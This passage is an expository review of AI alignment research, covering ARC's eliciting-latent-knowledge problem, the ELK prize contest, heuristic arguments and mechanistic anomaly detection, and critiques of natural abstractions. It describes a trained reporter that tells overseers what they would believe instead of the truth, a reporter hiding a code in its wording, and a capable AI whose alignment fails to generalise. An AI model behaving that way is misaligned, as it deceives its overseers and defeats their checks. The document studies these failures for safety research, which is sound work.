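To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

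- The direct translator reads the relevant variables in the predictor's net and converts them into the human's. Here it would find the points in space that contain the diamond and check whether they are inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

The two disagree only when the video fools people:

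| What happens | Video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | diamond | no | yes |

The training set has no correctly labelled examples of the third kind, because nobody who sees one knows the right answer. On the other two kinds, both reporters match the human label every time, so they have the same training loss. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it copies them. Adding cases that had fooled the people labelling them would increase that advantage.

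### Builder and breaker

ARC worked by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that the strategy might produce from it. The builder can argue that this scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter instead. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new strategy.

One plausible counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to rule out a strategy. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, without leaving time to find another. The standard also let them work quickly, with simple imaginary predictors and no experiments. They counted a case as a counterexample only if the reporter gave a plainly wrong answer to a simple question that it understood, when the predictor had the information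 to answer correctly.

The builder's first idea was to improve the labels:

1. *The person operating the vault labels the data.* An operator who has planned a trick knows about it even if observers miss it. But a reporter could search the human's net thoroughly for every trick a person might think of. It would still miss tricks that rely on physics no human understands.
2. *AI assistants help people learn more science.* This would extend the human's net. But training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, might pick up some knowledge much more cheaply than anything resembling science. People could not keep up at a reasonable cost.
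3. *People adopt the net that predicts best.* This would close the gap in knowledge, but the best net might have no variable for "diamond", and then nobody could use it to answer the question.

The third failure leads to ontology identification, the problem of working out how an AI system's concepts correspond to human ones. ARC concentrated on this problem, though it could not say whether the problem made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the correspondence should be fairly simple, at least for things like diamonds. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about messy mismatches, in which a person would not recognise a network's internal variables as abstractions.

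### Penalising the wrong reporter

If better data cannot separate the two reporters, developers might still be able to steer training toward one by adding a penalty to the loss based on how each reporter works internally. Both reporters have the same loss on the data, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss.

One candidate is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, including how every concept relates to every other. The direct translator needs only a rule for locating each human concept in the predictor's net, which sounds simpler. The breaker replies by making the predictor's net larger and stranger. If the net describes a room in terms of quantum fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and finally people before it can count the people in the room. Each layer makes the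 translator more complicated, while the simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human's net, so at some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

A penalty on computation time holds up better. The simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, looking things up could also be slow, and the simulator's inference might be easy on the training cases. Adding very hard cases does not obviously help, since both reporters could fail on a problem like breaking a code. Christiano and colleagues left the idea open. They found this counterexample less conclusive than the others, because a cleverly chosen dataset might still give the translator a large enough advantage.

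They also considered penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor calculates late, but this can favour a dishonest reporter. The penalty was meant to favour the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, while the simulator seems to need the predicted video, which comes last. But suppose a robber rigs the camera perfectly and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter that predicts their belief can answer at that point. An honest reporter has to wait for the robber's decision and gets a larger penalty.

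Most of these objections assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating from the predictor. If this is false for real networks, some of the rejected methods might work. ARC's pen-and-paper exercises could not show whether the assumption holds. Later researchers used the name ELK for experiments that did test real networks, using probes, which are small models that read a network's internal activity.

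### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that ARC's existing counterexamples did not defeat. New entries also had to address any counterexamples ARC had since added in the comments. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom received a total of $70,000.

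The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the final figures in *ELK prize results*. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and none came close to the maximum on offer. A prize meant that ARC needed a new counterexample, or a more pessimistic assumption, to defeat the proposal, not that ARC thought the proposal worked.

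About half of the prizes went to versions of one idea: rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help, while a simulator's answers contain nothing that isn't already in the video. The simplest objection is that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Several entrants prevented this by restricting the wording or requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that a reporter could still put the code into details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. When tampering is possible, nobody can check whether it has happened either.

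Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to require that a reporter's answers change smoothly. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. That attempt barely differs from the one before, but the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". However, a small change inside the predictor can reflect a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answer would have to jump too.

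ARC said that the number and quality of the entries surprised it, and that several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. This suggests that ARC had covered the more obvious strategies well. The convergence is only weak evidence that the problem has no solution, because the entrants all started from the same report and had to answer the same list of counterexamples.

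The contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Xu, as Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* while it was open. Karnofsky went on to win prizes himself. The 2021 report had expressed optimism that there would be significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. By then ARC had no solution, but it had a long list of failed strategies and a new approach.

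### Estimates without proof

ARC's new approach was to look at why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. It might do so because the diamond will be there or because someone will rig the camera. To distinguish these reasons, ARC needed an exact account of what it means for a computation to produce an output for a particular reason.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) considered two existing ways to explain a neural network's behavior. Interpretability research looks for explanations that people can understand, but large networks may not always have any. A computer can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it, but even simple facts about a small network may be impossible to prove. They proposed heuristic arguments as a third option, which a computer could also check, though they give only a best guess.

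Their basic step is the presumption of independence. For two quantities X and Y with no known relationship, it sets the average of the product to the product of the averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many pairs. The estimate doesn't require a proof, but new considerations can change it. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

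Sometimes a correction overturns the conclusion. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until someone notices that one of the two is always even. A less obvious case is the equation a³ + b³ = c³, which has no solutions in positive whole numbers, even though treating cubes as randomly scattered numbers suggests that it almost certainly does. The estimate fails because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, and there are no small solutions to start from.

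### What a heuristic estimator does

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and determines whether the proof is valid. Without a valid proof, it gives no information about whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator takes a precise definition of a number X and any set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It needs to accept several arguments at once because none of them settles the value of X. One argument may give a reason to think that X is large, and another a reason to think it is small.

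The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Its estimates add up, so the estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
3. It respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
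4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate for XY is the product of its estimates for X and Y.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They stated the fourth and sixth only informally, so part of the problem was to define "irrelevant" and "related".

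Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator starts with a guess of 0 for their sum. If someone proves that A is +1, the guess should rise to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new guess is worse than the old one. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can push an estimate far from the true value this way. Hearing from both sides doesn't always help, because one side may have arguments that move the estimate further. They thought this was probably a problem only for badly behaved quantities, and wrote that if it affected ordinary ones too, it would call the whole project into question.

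Sampling also gives a best guess, often a very good one. One can estimate how often a program outputs 1 by running it on a thousand random inputs and counting. But sampling is infeasible for very rare events, since it would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². Sampling also doesn't explain why the program behaves as it does, and it works equally well on code scrambled beyond recognition.

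ARC wanted estimators that reason from a program's structure to its behaviour, which the paper calls deductive estimators. Suppose X is the sum of a trillion numbers whose average, as far as anyone can tell, should be 0, but a random sample of a thousand of them are all 7. Sampling would give an estimate of 7 trillion for X. A deductive estimator would give 7,000, because it has the values of only a thousand terms and no argument about the rest. The sampling estimate is almost certainly far better. The deductive estimate shows that there is some unexplained reason why the numbers are all 7, and an argument that supplied this reason would make the two estimates agree.

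### A small example

The paper's test case is a tiny network that calculates (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) from two independent random inputs, z₁ and z₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the network's average output.

The simplest method, mean propagation, works forward through the network and treats all quantities as independent. The mean of z₁ + z₂ is 0 and the mean of 1 + z₂ is 1, so the estimate for their product is 0 × 1 = 0.

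This does not account for z₂ appearing in both factors. Covariance propagation also tracks how quantities vary together. The covariance of z₁ + z₂ with 1 + z₂ is the variance of z₂, which is 1. The average of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. This is exactly right, because the product expands to z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², whose terms average 0, 0, 0 and 1.

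Covariances are not always enough. Take a single input z and build up z⁶ by multiplication:

| Quantity | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z⁴ = z² × z² | 0 | 1 × 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| z⁶ = z² × z⁴ | 0 | 1 × 3 + 4 = 7 | 15 |

In the last row, covariance propagation estimates the covariance of z² and z⁴ as 4, but the true value is 12. The method assumes that any three quantities follow a joint normal distribution, which fails here because z² is never negative. The missing 8 comes from a three-way interaction that pairwise covariances cannot express. Christiano and colleagues handle such interactions with cumulants, which extend covariance to groups of three or more quantities. They reported that tracking more cumulants kept improving their estimates but required more computation. They did not publish the experiments.

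A large network has far too many groups of quantities to track, and this is where arguments come in. In this setting, an argument is a list of the interactions worth following, and the estimator sets all the others to zero. This can give absurd results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y with Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z, so the estimator treats it as 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

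1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

A square cannot have a negative average, so the estimator breaks the third property, respect for proofs. Because X and Z both vary closely with Y, a sensible repair is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to make such a repair for higher-order interactions without an exponential increase in computing time.

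### From estimates to anomalies

ARC described this mathematical problem as "currently central" to its approach to ELK. Christiano (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, posted the same month, explained the connection. The plan, which he had developed with Xu, has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which the predictor expects the video to show a safe diamond and people are confident that nobody has tampered with the cameras.
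2. Find a heuristic argument that explains why the predictor expects this in those cases.
3. When a new plan also leads to a predicted video of a safe diamond, check whether the same argument explains the prediction. If it does not, flag the plan.

Suppose the vault has ten cameras and the predictor forecasts that all of them will show the diamond. If the images were independent and each had an even chance of showing it, all ten would do so about once in a thousand times. An argument could explain the agreement by tracing all ten predictions to a variable in the predictor that tracks the diamond. If a thief will feed one old recording to every camera, the predictor again forecasts ten matching images, but the variable for the diamond no longer explains them.

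The method does not require training a reporter, so a human simulator cannot succeed by copying what people believe. People must supply a set of cases they trust, but they do not have to understand the argument as long as a computer can check it. The method would answer a narrower question than ELK, whether a prediction that looks good has its usual cause, but this is enough to detect the thief.

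In 2022 almost every part of this was still a hope. ARC had no estimator with the properties it wanted, so it could not say exactly what counts as an explanation. The paper describes how an estimator should use arguments, but not how to find them for a network with billions of weights. ARC also had no definition of what it means for the same argument to explain a prediction. Because every new case differs from the old ones in some way, a strict test would raise the alarm whenever the lighting changed, while a loose one might accept "something makes the cameras show a diamond" as the usual explanation and miss the theft.

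The plan also assumes that an explanation exists. Christiano and colleagues conjectured that striking patterns in mathematics do not occur by pure coincidence, and that some heuristic argument always makes them plausible. Their evidence came mostly from number theory. They took a random sample from a Wikipedia list of 105 unsolved problems and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75%, though they warned against taking the figure too seriously. They thought the conjecture would probably be difficult or impossible to prove for any interesting estimator. Even if it is true of mathematics, the shortest explanation of what a trained network does might be too long to be useful.

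When Filan interviewed Xu in July 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still hoped that heuristic arguments would provide a mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly". Other researchers have since tried to detect anomalies without one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, tests the idea on deliberately altered datasets. ARC has moved towards the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that estimates made from a network's weights can do at least as well as random sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and "mostly on the back burner". The researcher wrote that nobody had yet turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work.

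## 2021 to 2022: the first reviewers' verdicts

Reviewers began to judge these agendas while researchers were still setting them out. Their verdicts differ a good deal, partly because some reviewers asked where a donation would do the most good, others whether an idea could be used with neural networks in time, and others whether a plan dealt with the hardest part of alignment at all.

### Advice for donors and newcomers

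The 2021 edition of Larks's donor survey covered work from December 2020 to November 2021. Larks judged each organisation's output against its budget and looked at its reserves to see how urgently it needed money. A group with good research could therefore be a poor choice for donors if it already had enough money.

This method suited young theoretical groups badly. ARC published its report on ELK in mid-December 2021, about two weeks after Larks's review period ended, so it was not counted in that year's output. Wentworth worked independently and had no organisational budget to compare with his posts. There was no later edition that could have covered either of them. Larks wrote afterwards that the surveys had become a large and rather painful job, and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

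Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an unfinished draft he wrote for newcomers while an intern at DeepMind, grouped research by its motivation. Most alignment theory falls under what he called deconfusion, which means getting clearer about concepts such as agency, goals and values so that later work addresses the right problem. He first thought this work "ridiculously ambitious", hard to direct and short of feedback on whether it was useful. He became much more favourable after looking at examples that had worked, including Christiano's early posts on what it would mean for an AI system to want to help people, as well as probability theory, group theory and game theory. These examples show that clarifying a concept can be enormously useful, but he picked them because they succeeded, so they don't show how often such work fails.

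Nanda also explained why people might rank theory differently even if they agree about its quality. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, is less than ten years away, it makes sense to work on the most powerful current systems. If it is several decades away, theory has more time to become useful. He noticed that people who expect alignment to be very hard tend to be keener on theory. He advised supporting a range of approaches and choosing work that suits one's skills.

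Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, divided the field differently in 2022. She separated work on the components of an aligned system from work that makes those components easier to get right, and put foundational theory in the second group, alongside interpretability. This gives theory a supporting role but doesn't rank the theoretical agendas.

### Larsen and Lifland's ratings

Larsen and Lifland gave the most detailed verdicts of the period, with their opinions kept apart from their summaries. They described the four agendas' size and type in 2022 as follows:

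| Agenda | People | Started | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, at ARC | 3 researchers | April 2021 | mostly conceptual |
| Wentworth's work, including natural abstractions | about 2 FTE | around August 2019 | mostly conceptual |
| Infra-Bayesianism, listed under MIRI | no separate figure | no separate date | mostly conceptual |
| Shard theory, by Team Shard | about 4–6 people | spring 2022 | mixed |

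ARC had three researchers, but that number only roughly indicates the size of the ELK agenda. It includes Beth Barnes, who was working on tests of whether language models could seek power, and leaves out people elsewhere, such as the DeepMind researchers who had entered ARC's prize contest. Rohin Shah of DeepMind mentioned their work in a comment on the review.

Most of the opinions are Larsen's. He put the chance that deep learning would scale to AGI at about 95%, and he repeatedly objected to proposals that did not explain how to train a deep learning system to have the right values. His median estimate was that AGI would arrive in about ten years. An agenda did well by his standard if it could be applied to trained networks before then.

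He considered ELK one of the most promising approaches, because progress seemed possible and a solution would be directly useful. If a reporter could reveal what a model believed, developers could look for deceptive thoughts during training and correct them, or stop training altogether. But Larsen had several doubts:

- There might be no solution to ELK, even in theory, or it might be too hard to implement.
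- Training a model against the reporter's answers would push the model towards whatever cases the reporter gets wrong.
- A reporter that had to be smarter than the predictor might cooperate with it, or become dangerous itself.

The second doubt applies to almost any detector that developers use as a training signal. It is weaker if they use the reporter only to decide when to stop. Larsen also noted that an honest reporter would not reveal how the model works inside, which people would need to know to find the model's goal and replace it.

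Larsen's half-joking summary of Wentworth's plan has four steps. The first is to sort out what agency is, the second is to build an AI system that learns human values, the third is blank and the fourth is "profit". Wentworth was on the first step, studying which kinds of agents tend to emerge from evolution, markets and neural network training. Larsen thought it very plausible that different systems form the same abstractions of physical objects. If they did, understanding why would solve ontology identification. His main reservation was that abstractions depend heavily on the environment, and an AGI might learn in one quite unlike ours. He was also keen on Wentworth's search for modules in neural networks, which he thought could make it possible to interpret large models.

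Larsen was harder on Kosoy's agenda. He gave theory of this type less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, but said he would be much more optimistic if there were more of it. He credited infra-Bayesianism with directly addressing non-realisability, the problem of learning when no hypothesis is fully true. He was uneasy about the monotonicity principle because it applies even to programs that involve suffering. It was also unclear whether Kosoy's alignment proposal, PreDCA, would ensure that a trained system pursued the goal it was given. Still, if alignment required a formal understanding of AI systems, he and Lifland knew of no direction nearly as promising.

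Larsen gave Kosoy's agenda a low probability and wrote more warmly about Wentworth's, but the two verdicts are hard to compare because he gave no probability for natural abstractions. He did have a reason to treat them differently, since MIRI's researchers usually began by writing down the properties a theory should have, whereas Wentworth began with structures that already exist, including trained networks.

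Larsen judged Team Shard favorably because it was asking the same question he was, how training produces particular values in a system. He thought its way of looking at alignment was already useful, even if nothing else came of it. Lifland was unsure whether he agreed with shard theory's core claims, but thought the research people had proposed based on it was generally useful.

In Team Shard's entry, Larsen credited shard theory with the insight that reward is not what a trained system aims for but a signal that reinforces whatever led to it. After a reader complained in the comments that informed people had known this for at least five years, Larsen and Lifland added a note that the idea was not new. Other readers doubted that it was true in general. One argued that an agent which plans by maximising a reward function does have reward as its target. Another replied that such agents, including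 AlphaZero, usually consult a learned estimate of how good a situation is, and that this estimate can differ from the real reward. A reader who asked for rigorous work on the question was not satisfied with the papers others suggested.

Commenters also disagreed about how to judge research. A reader who ran a university laboratory objected that the review had left out most academic groups. Another said that the field should evaluate papers by their technical content and stop relying on their authors' motives. One reviewer answered that academic papers were quick to summarise, but that it was hard to tell from them how the research was supposed to reduce the risk from AI. By contrast, researchers who post theoretical agendas on the forums explain at length why their work matters, but checking the mathematics takes much longer than the reviewers had. A review based on motivation will therefore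 tend to favour theoretical agendas.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, judged the whole field by whether its plans addressed one problem, which he called the sharp left turn. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, but that whatever had kept it aligned would not. He usually compares this to humans, who invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for having children.

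He asked whether a plan would help with this problem if it achieved its own goals, so a plan could pass even if he expected it to fail. His example of real progress was a way to build an AGI that would reliably fill the universe with diamond and would keep that goal after its abilities took off. Such an AGI would be terrible to build, but it would show that people could point a highly capable system at a goal they chose, which he thought nobody had any idea how to do.

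ELK did not pass. Christiano was on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it, so he worked from conversations with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. He raised two objections:

1. The new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks, which genes do not encode. If an AI system's abilities grew in a similar way, developers might be unable to remove bad behaviour by adjusting its weights, at least not quickly.
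2. The system's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. Someone who had scanned mammals' brains throughout evolution might understand the visual cortex very well, and then have no idea how to interpret a human thinking about topology. A reporter could fail in the same way just when people needed it most.

If the reporter did keep up, it would also have to be extremely capable, and people would then need a way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn. Soares concluded that the plan assumed the hard problem away.

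Soares was much more positive about natural abstractions, because a theory of why minds form certain concepts might still apply to a mind whose concepts had changed completely. Identifying those concepts would be the first step towards directing the system at one of them. But he did not believe the key hypothesis, and thought it slightly more likely that interpretability would succeed so well that people could understand and redirect one of the first AGIs. He considered success very unlikely in both cases but thought both approaches were worth a serious effort.

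Soares also passed Kosoy's work, though he discussed it only briefly, alongside that of other researchers MIRI supported. He thought they had identified confusing aspects of how minds work, and that clearing these up would shed some light on the problem. At the pace of the previous decade, he expected this kind of research to need about a century to produce an understanding good enough for alignment. Early breakthroughs might speed it up, as might having fifty people work on it instead of three to six. He acknowledged that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, most of the researchers he thought were doing new work on the problem, so it was no coincidence that he approved of them. The test and the funding came from the same view of alignment, so his approval is not independent support for either.

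Soares judged that natural abstractions and about three MIRI-supported approaches addressed part of the hard problem, and that at least nine others, including ELK, assumed it away or tried to avoid it. He did not give shard theory a separate section.

### What the researchers replied

Soares wrote most of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers, and admitted that he had probably misunderstood some of them. One reader said that they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of invented paraphrases without quoting what people had written. Another thought that checking every section would have made such a broad post too much work to write. The researchers' replies suggest that he did misunderstand them in at least two cases.

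The first was ELK. A researcher on the project pointed out that its supporters wanted a model's answers to a limited set of questions about what an action would lead to. They did not plan to ask whether the model was being deceptive, because it might not know, and they were comfortable not understanding most of its thinking. ELK was meant to help choose the right training objective ("outer alignment"), while the sharp left turn looked to this researcher more like a failure of the trained system to adopt that objective ("inner alignment"). On this account, Soares was right that ELK would not solve his problem, but ELK was not meant to solve it. The correction also applies to Larsen, who had hoped that ELK would reveal deceptive thoughts.

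The second was natural abstractions. Soares had written that Wentworth was now mostly trying to describe human values, and that nobody was spending much time on the part of the agenda Soares liked. Wentworth answered that he had never spent much time on describing values, and that he was working on how cognitive systems represent abstractions and how those representations match structures in the environment. He wanted claims he could test on many existing systems, and theorems showing that the claims would extend to new kinds of systems. This is very close to what Soares had said the field needed.

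Christiano disagreed with the whole approach. He thought researchers should work on the hardest concrete difficulties they could understand, even if they had a vague sense that worse ones would follow. He did not find that the sharp left turn kept coming up as an obstacle when he examined particular plans. He took the objection that the reporter might stop understanding the system to mean either that ELK might be unsolvable or, again, that the system might learn by something other than gradient descent, and neither reading helped him see why ELK was hard. He allowed that Soares might reasonably find ARC's hopes too vague to engage with, because he felt roughly the same about Soares's arguments.

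Wentworth replied that this method would fail whenever the hard part was finding a concrete version of the problem. Christiano said that by "concrete" he meant that people could discuss examples of a difficulty, show how it defeats particular methods, and change their minds if it failed to appear where they expected, not that it had to be formalised. ARC's builder-and-breaker game worked this way. This is a reasonable defence, but Wentworth's worry remains, because a researcher who works only on difficulties that are already clear may never reach the unclear ones.

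Other researchers questioned whether the sharp left turn would happen. Shah agreed that the plans he favoured did not engage with it much, and said this was because he thought it unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right. Another commenter objected to the comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution shaped people's learning processes and reward circuits rather than their individual goals, so the way a person acquires values over a lifetime might be a better guide to how AI systems acquire them. Shard theory starts from much the same idea. If that idea is right, birth control is poor evidence that training will fail to instil the intended values.

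### One agenda, three standards

Verdicts on ELK could depend heavily on the reviewer's standard. Larks compared an organization's output for the year with its budget, which would have given ARC no credit for ELK in 2021 because the report came out too late. A year later, Larsen rated ELK among the most promising approaches in the field, while Soares thought it did not address the main problem.

The difference between the last two is substantive, since Larsen accepted most of MIRI's arguments about why alignment is hard. His case for ELK rested on each step of gradient descent changing a network only slightly. A model that started to become misaligned would be only a little misaligned at first, so the reporter could catch the problem and training could correct it. Soares's first objection was to this assumption. One commenter on his post suggested that a trained model could think, learn and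 plan for a billion subjective seconds, or about 32 years, between one adjustment of its weights and the next. A sharp left turn could then happen without any training step for developers to inspect.

Larsen estimated about a 70% chance that AGI capabilities would jump too fast for Barnes's tests of language models to help. A jump that fast might also leave too little time for a reporter to catch a model becoming misaligned, and Larsen does not explain in his entry on ELK why it would be less vulnerable. By his own estimates, he seems too optimistic about ELK, unless he expected the jump to come from gradient descent itself.

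Larsen and Soares both thought Kosoy's agenda would probably come too late. Larsen gave it less than a 10% chance of being useful in time, and Soares expected research of this kind to need about a century. Soares still counted it in the field's favour because he wanted many more attempts on the hard problem and did not mind if most of them failed, whereas Larsen was judging whether it was likely to help within about ten years.

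Any verdict on theory therefore depends partly on when AGI is expected, and the reviewers' forecasts differed. Lifland's median was 25 to 30 years, with only a 10–15% chance of AGI within ten. He gave no separate opinion on infra-Bayesianism, but on his forecast it would have had more than twice as long to connect with deep learning. Larsen expected the field to keep growing exponentially, so that most safety research would happen shortly before AGI. He recognised that delay would do more harm if alignment needed work that one researcher could do in ten years but ten researchers could not do in one. Developing a new mathematical theory may well be work of that kind, and if so, the researchers he expected to arrive late would do little to speed it up.

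## 2023: detailed critiques of natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism

Larsen and Lifland had spent about three hours on each agenda, too little time to check a proof. In 2023, several people who had worked through the mathematics of natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism published their objections. Either theory can make AI safer only if its theorems are true and informative, they describe what trained networks do, and that knowledge helps people control an AI system. The critics found problems with each of these conditions, and the researchers behind the theories accepted a surprising number of the objections.

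### Nine claims in place of one

In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) divided Wentworth's hypothesis more finely than he had. They met him to check their understanding and showed him a draft. They mainly distinguished two claims. The universality hypothesis, a claim about minds, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis, a mathematical claim, is that these abstractions are functions of information that appears in many parts of a system at once.

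They split universality into four claims, which they illustrated partly with a rotating gear:

1. Most cognitive systems draw on the same small pool of information. One may track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.
2. The pool consists of fairly distinct concepts. Speed and temperature are natural, but arbitrary mathematical blends of the two are not.
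3. A general intelligence can learn any of these concepts once it needs to. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, needs only a few examples.
4. Humans and machine learning models both use concepts from this pool.

The redundancy hypothesis also has four parts: that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, that this information can be defined precisely, that most information in our universe is not redundant, and that this is because noise and chaos destroy most details as they spread. A gear's speed is redundant because one can estimate it from any small patch of the gear. The ninth claim, that the universe allows good summaries at all, is background to the others, and some version of it is uncontroversial.

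Under one of Wentworth's definitions, information is redundant if it survives repeated resampling. Each step redraws one variable at random given the current values of all the others, and the process repeats many times with different variables. If coins A and B always match and coin C is independent, redrawing A changes nothing because B fixes its value, but redrawing C produces a fresh flip. After many rounds, the shared value of A and B survives and the original value of C is lost, so the system contains one bit of redundant information.

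This definition is too broad, since a single extra copy makes any detail redundant. Jenner and colleagues noted that several variables should be redrawn at a time, so that only information with many copies survives, but nobody had a principled way to choose how many variables to redraw.

### What the theorems support

Jenner and colleagues wrote out full proofs of two of Wentworth's results, about a year and a half after he published sketches of them. One was the telephone theorem, which concerns the information that survives a long chain of messages. The other was his generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. If many variables have few direct connections, and a short summary keeps everything they reveal about some underlying parameters, then most of the variables must follow an exponential-family distribution, a class that includes the normal distribution. Jenner and colleagues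 left a few technical conditions of this second result to be clarified.

The main theorems were sound, but they supported less of the agenda than a reader might have thought. Wentworth had hoped to show that natural abstractions lead to exponential-family distributions, but he told the critics that his proof was wrong and that he now thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be false. The results connecting redundant information to his other definitions had only rough proof sketches.

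None of the theorems implied any form of universality or showed that abstractions are distinct concepts, since the mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system together, without dividing it into parts. The theorems also did not establish that there is little redundant information, even though Wentworth had described a closely related claim as "basically proven". In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the critics traced this to the telephone theorem, which he had cited as showing that distant parts interact through a low-dimensional summary, although the theorem does not limit the summary's size.

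Wentworth basically agreed with the objection. He wrote that he had been overexcited and had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that there would be few conserved quantities. His concession does not make the hypothesis less likely to be true, because the critics thought everyday examples already gave it substantial support. They wanted people to stop counting the theorems as further evidence.

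One commenter on the critique added that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning to establish which abstractions a system can learn from limited data and computing power. Researchers in Kosoy's field study such questions, which Wentworth's theorems did not address.

### Three gaps in the definitions

Jenner and colleagues pointed out that Wentworth's results measure how much information a system has but not how the system stores it. Suppose that a function f scrambles a message X with a code that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. In information-theoretic terms, f(X) contains everything X does, but someone who has only f(X) cannot read the message. Two networks could therefore contain the same information about trees while people could read it in only one of them. This objection concerns the step from the mathematics to trained networks, and it is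 serious because the alignment plan depends on finding human concepts inside an AI system. Wentworth fully agreed and said it had been his main focus for the past month.

The definitions also depend on which variables one starts with. The critics' example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of some point. To put numbers on it, let c be −1 or +1 with equal probability, let d be an independent random number between −1 and 1, and place the particles at

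x₁ = c + d/2 and x₂ = c − d/2

Each particle's position, x₁ or x₂, then reveals which side the pair is on. Redrawing x₁ given x₂ leaves it on the same side, so the side is preserved under resampling and counts as redundant information. But the centre of mass, c, and the distance between the particles, d, describe the same system. These two variables are independent, so redrawing c given d picks a new side at random, and resampling preserves no information. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory did not determine which one is right.

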